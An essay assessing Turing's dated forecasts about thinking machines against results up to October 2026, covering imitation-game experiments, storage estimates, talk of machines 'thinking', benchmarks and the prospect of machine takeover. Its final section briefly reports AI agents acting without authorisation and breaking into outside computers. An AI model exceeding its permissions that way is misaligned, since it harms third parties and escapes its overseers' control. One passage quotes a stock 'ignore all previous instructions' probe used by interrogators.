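Turing gave dates for five of his forecasts about thinking machines. Three were for around 2000, and none of those came true by then, though machines have since done what two of them described. He gave no date for his forecast that machines would surpass people soon after they began to think, so whether it came true depends on when machine thinking began.

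| Made in | Forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | An average interrogator has at most a "70 per cent. chance of making the right identification" after five minutes | About 2000 | Came true about 25 years late, on machines with far more storage |
| 1950 | People can speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" | End of the century | Not yet true |
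| May 1951 | It is "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine typed the answers | End of the century | Came true about 25 years late, for short conversations |
| May 1951 | The danger of machines surpassing people, "if it comes at all", comes within a millennium | About 2951 | Open |
| January 1952 | It takes "at least 100 years" before a machine stands any chance with no questions barred | Not before 2052 | Probably too cautious |
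| About 1951 | Once machine thinking starts, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" | None | Depends on the starting date |

Turing claimed little authority for his dates. He told his listeners that his May 1951 forecast about typed answers was only his opinion and that there was "plenty of room for others".

### A 70 per cent chance after five minutes

In *Mind*, Turing wrote that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to programme computers "with a storage capacity of about 10^9" to play the imitation game well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent. chance of making the right identification".

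A machine therefore has to win only 30 games in 100, well below the 50 per cent that researchers now use as a pass mark. Some writers have mistakenly reversed the figure, saying Turing predicted that machines would fool interrogators 70 per cent of the time.

No program came close to fulfilling Turing's forecast in 2000. At the Loebner Prize contest that January, judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. Because they questioned one witness at a time, judges determined not to be fooled could call every witness a machine. But a program good enough to win 30 games in 100 should still have fooled at least one judge.

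ELIZA's results in San Diego show how low the 30 per cent mark is. This 1960s program would have passed it with two more wins against online workers in the five-minute games. But it did worse in the other games, and some of its wins came from interrogators who thought it too rude to be an AI. Few people in 2000 would have expected an AI to be polite, so ELIZA's score is weak evidence that the forecast came true on time.

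Eugene Goostman's 33 per cent in 2014 is just above the 30 per cent mark, but it rests on only thirty judges. The language models with a persona prompt provide much better evidence. LLaMA-3.1-405B's worst result was against the students, where it still won 45 per cent of its games, and its true rate there was very probably above 30 per cent. Turing's forecast was about what it would be possible to programme, so the relevant date is when this became possible, not when researchers ran the experiment. Meta released the model in July 2024, so the forecast had come true by then at the latest, after about seventy-four years rather than the fifty Turing predicted.

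The models needed detailed advice on how to seem human. Jones and Bergen defend giving it, arguing that every AI system needs some kind of programming or instruction, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Their defence seems fair here, because Turing's forecast was about computers that people had programmed to play the game, and a persona prompt is a short programme in English.

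### Storage, speed and sixty programmers

Turing measured storage in binary digits, so his 10^9 comes to 125 megabytes. He based the figure partly on estimates of the brain's capacity, which then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower values and suspected that most of the brain's storage held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9, twice that amount.

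LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up

405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12

binary digits, which is about 6,500 times Turing's figure, or more than 3,000 copies of the encyclopaedia. It is also well inside the range of estimates for the brain that he thought too high for this purpose.

This doesn't prove that 10^9 bits is too few. LLaMA stores several languages besides English and a lot of computer code, none of which it needs to pass for a student in San Diego. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has about 124 million parameters, and at 8 bits each they would fit Turing's limit almost exactly. It writes grammatical sentences but soon becomes incoherent, so it would probably not win 30 games in 100. Engineers have since learned to make small models much more capable, and somebody may yet build a good player of the size Turing had in mind.

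For many years, computers had enough storage but lacked the programs to pass the test. BBC's *Alan Turing* says that its writer's iPhone has more than 500 times the storage Turing asked for, and that passing the test still seems a long way off. Turing said in 1950 that the problem was mainly programming, and that engineering would probably keep up.

Turing was wrong about speed, at least for the machines that have succeeded. In *Mind* he wrote that computers probably did not need to be any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at the same time, while the Manchester computer did one operation after another. LLaMA needs roughly 800 billion operations to produce each word or part of a word. A computer doing a thousand operations a second, slightly faster than the Manchester computer, would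 take about 26 years to produce one.

He also estimated how long people would need to write the programme by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of programme a day himself, and he reckoned that about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". The sum is

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9

digits. This agrees with his figure for storage, provided that nobody takes a day off. With 250 working days a year he would have needed eighty people.

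Turing wanted a quicker method than programming by hand, and proposed teaching a machine as one teaches a child. Nobody could have made today's models without a method of this kind, because people would not know which numbers to write for the parameters. Even if they did, sixty people writing at Turing's speed would need about 300,000 years to write out the parameters of LLaMA.

The machine's education has been much longer than Turing expected. He assumed, as a first approximation, that it would take about as much work as educating a human child. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained LLaMA 3.1 on more than 15 trillion words and parts of words, over 100,000 times as many. The training also consists mostly of predicting text, without a teacher. Turing was right that a machine would come to play the imitation game by learning, but he greatly underestimated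 the storage and training needed for the method that worked.

### Speaking of machines as thinking

Turing also predicted in *Mind* that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

A poll is a good way to check this forecast, because the forecast is about how people talk and what reply they expect. Turing ridiculed Gallup polls as a way to settle a different question, whether machines think.

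IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* describes a small BBC poll of listeners to the January 1952 radio discussion, which reached an audience of about 100,000. More than half of those polled gave the programme one of the top two marks, but some rejected its subject outright. They objected that thinking was "the God-given prerogative of man" and that computers would "never be anything other than a cleverly constructed mass of metal".

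The claim that machines can think was still disputed at the end of the century. In May 1997, after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the computer scientist Drew McDermott published an article in *The New York Times* called "Yes, Computers Can Think", a title that suggests he expected disagreement. Douglas Hofstadter had told the newspaper in 1996 that he used to believe chess required thought and now realised that it didn't, which left his opinion of machines unchanged.

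The way people talk about machines has changed more than their opinion of whether machines think. For decades people have said that a slow computer is "thinking", and no one corrects them because no one takes them literally. AI companies now sell models with a "thinking" mode and display the word while the user waits. Turing's forecast has come true on the loosest reading, which requires only that people use the word without being corrected. But he also predicted that educated opinion would change, and these uses of the word are weak evidence that it has.

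Surveys suggest that many people credit language models with intelligence. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center reported in *Close Encounters of the AI Kind* (2025) that 49 per cent of American adults who used language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. The figure excludes adults who did not use the models. Some users may also have taken "smart" to mean having a lot of knowledge, as a reference book does.

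Journalists seem to be more careful. Jo Mackiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, searched a very large collection of English-language news for pairings of "AI" or "ChatGPT" with verbs such as "think", "know" and "understand". They found these pairings less common than one might expect. The verb most often paired with "AI" was "needs", and in many cases the writer meant only that a system needs a lot of data, much as a car needs petrol.

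The dispute over Chen and colleagues' comment in *Nature* is more informative, because it took place among the educated people Turing had in mind. They were arguing about human-level intelligence, so the milder claim that machines think might meet less resistance. Still, anyone who makes that claim to philosophers or computer scientists today should expect to defend it. A good survey would ask people whether machines think, and then whether they would expect an educated friend to argue if they said that machines do. The second question matters more for Turing's forecast, since people can hold an opinion and know that others will object to it.

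### Two dates for a convincing imitation

In May 1951, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing called it "probable" that by the end of the century people could programme a machine to answer questions in such a way that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether the answers came from a man or from the machine. This forecast is stronger than the one in *Mind*, because an interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time is not finding the task extremely difficult.

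It failed in 2000 for the same reason. For short conversations it has since come true. Turing was imagining a single witness, so Jones and Bergen's two-party experiment of 2024 is the closer match. Its interrogators were right about real people 67 per cent of the time and about GPT-4 46 per cent of the time. If half the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, interrogators would have been right in

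(67 + 46) / 2 = 56.5

per cent of games. They would have scored 50 by tossing a coin.

But Turing was thinking of something like an oral examination, and these were five-minute chats. The software for the later three-party games also made some of his own questions impractical. In his first example, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, but the software limited each message to 300 characters, about half the length of Shakespeare's sonnet about a summer's day.

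The task may also be easier for people who know how to steer a conversation off its usual course. Only a few people in the three-party games did this, for example by typing random letters or telling the witness to ignore all its previous instructions.

In the January 1952 discussion, eight months after the BBC talk, Turing gave a much later date. Newman supposed that the match between a man and a machine would be a long time off if the machine was to stand any chance "with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

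IEEE Spectrum uses this reply to call it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century. That is consistent with the forecast in *Mind*, which was about fooling interrogators 30 per cent of the time. It is hard to reconcile with the talk of May 1951, because a machine has more or less passed the test if it is extremely difficult to guess who is answering.

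Turing probably chose the hundred years in advance, since the four speakers read from scripts and he had changed his more than the others had changed theirs. Caution in response to criticism doesn't explain why he abandoned his earlier end-of-century date. Archibald Clow, a BBC producer who met him in 1950, thought that a bad reception for the *Mind* paper might be making him "excessively cautious", but Turing repeated the end-of-century date on the air after that meeting.

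Turing more likely had a harder test in mind. Newman, who was offering to help set the questions, was an outstanding mathematician who had run a codebreaking section full of machines during the war. He would have been a much harder opponent than an average interrogator with five minutes.

Whether Turing was right to predict a wait of at least a hundred years depends on who questions the machine and for how long. In the San Diego games, interrogators could ask whatever they liked, and GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of the time. That is far more than "any chance", and it came 27 years before the earliest date that Turing thought possible. The games in Finland, where people had as long as they wanted, also suggest that his date was too late. But nobody has tested whether a machine can survive hours of questions from someone like Newman, so by that standard the forecast could still turn out to be right.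 As a next step, Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting one or several hours, and also tests with experts in AI or psychology.

I do not expect it to hold for another 26 years, though "any chance" is a very low standard that machines have already met against ordinary people.

### Within a thousand years

Turing gave his longest time frame in the same talk of May 1951, where he discussed the danger that machines might think more intelligently than people. He said that if this danger comes at all, "it will almost certainly be within the next millennium".

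Turing's forecast would be wrong only if machines first surpassed people after about 2951. If they never do, the condition in his forecast is not met. If they do so next year, he will have been right, but he would have been equally right had it happened at any time in the next nine centuries. He therefore deserves little credit for the forecast in either case.

Turing's description of the danger as "remote" is easier to test. If machines surpass people in the next few years, he will have been wrong, because some of his original audience will live to see it. A listener who was twenty in 1951 would be ninety-five in 2026.

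Turing made a safer forecast in the same talk, that people would go on using computers mainly for work planned in advance "for many years to come", and they did so for decades.

### How soon machines surpass people

In his talk to The '51 Society, Turing said machines would probably not take long to outstrip people "once the machine thinking method had started". Judging this forecast requires deciding when that method started.

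The earliest reasonable date for the start of machine thinking is the 1950s. Turing had written in *Mind* that machines would soon be able to improve their own programmes by observing the results of their behaviour. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a draughts program of roughly this kind, which got better with practice, and demonstrated it on American television in 1956. Seventy years later, people still do many kinds of intellectual work better than machines do. If machine thinking started in the 1950s, the forecast is therefore false, since seventy years is too long to count as "not long".

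But a draughts program falls far short of the machine Turing had described earlier in the talk, whose output would deserve about as much attention as a human mind's. If winning the imitation game, his own criterion, shows that a machine thinks, then machine thinking started much later, around 2024, or a year or two earlier if one counts the first models that could discuss almost any subject. On that view, the period he called "not long" has only just begun. Someone who agrees with Searle will say that it hasn't begun and that the forecast remains untested.

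Whether the prediction has come true also depends on what machines have to be better at. They were already faster than people at arithmetic in 1951, so Turing cannot have meant that. He imagined intellectuals struggling to keep up with the standard that machines set, which suggests he meant that machines would be better at most intellectual work.

Machines have improved very quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original problems with computer-checkable answers, and its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, corrected and shortened the set between those dates, so the two figures are not exactly comparable,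 but corrections cannot account for most of the rise. Very few mathematicians could do as well across so many specialities. The test does not measure the ability to choose which problems are worth working on, which is also part of a mathematician's job.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to ordinary cleverness. It consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The lower figure is fairer for comparing models. Either might count for Turing's purposes, since he asked what a suitably programmed machine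 could do, but neither shows a machine surpassing people, because people can already solve every game.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, this was about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. That is more than 270 times GPT-4's figure, about three years later. However, most of METR's tasks involve software, and succeeding at them half the time does not show that a model has surpassed skilled people.

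These results are more consistent with machines soon surpassing people, as Turing predicted, than with a long pause at the human level, but they do not yet show machines ahead of people in most intellectual work. If machine thinking began in the mid-2020s and machines still had no such lead by 2050, it would be reasonable to say Turing was wrong.

Machines might surpass human thinking sooner if AI systems speed up the research that improves them, as Good expected. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own AI research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models and has an interest in the result. That same month, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

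The two findings are compatible. Suppose that the 26 per cent represents a quarter or so of the time that research takes, and that Claude does its share instantly. The other 74 per cent takes as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35.

To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to take on half of the work and do it instantly. In practice, people also spend time supervising the work Claude leads, though Claude saves them some time by helping with other work. The share of work Claude leads could therefore keep rising for a while before anyone saw a large change in the pace. Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad expects, such as long experiments, could also keep the pace from ever changing much.

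Turing's forecast doesn't require this kind of feedback loop, and most of the progress since 2023 has probably come from human engineers making steady improvements.

### Taking control

Turing's prediction that machines would take control has no deadline either, and it has not come true. People still decide which models to train, what to use them for and when to withdraw them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4.5.

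Several times in 2026, AI agents acted without authorisation, in some cases by breaking into outside organisations' computers. These were serious failures of supervision, but each time the agents escaped only particular limits, and only temporarily, and they did not gain control over society. In the takeover that Turing borrowed from *Erewhon*, machines gain control because people come to depend on them, which could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner had authorised.
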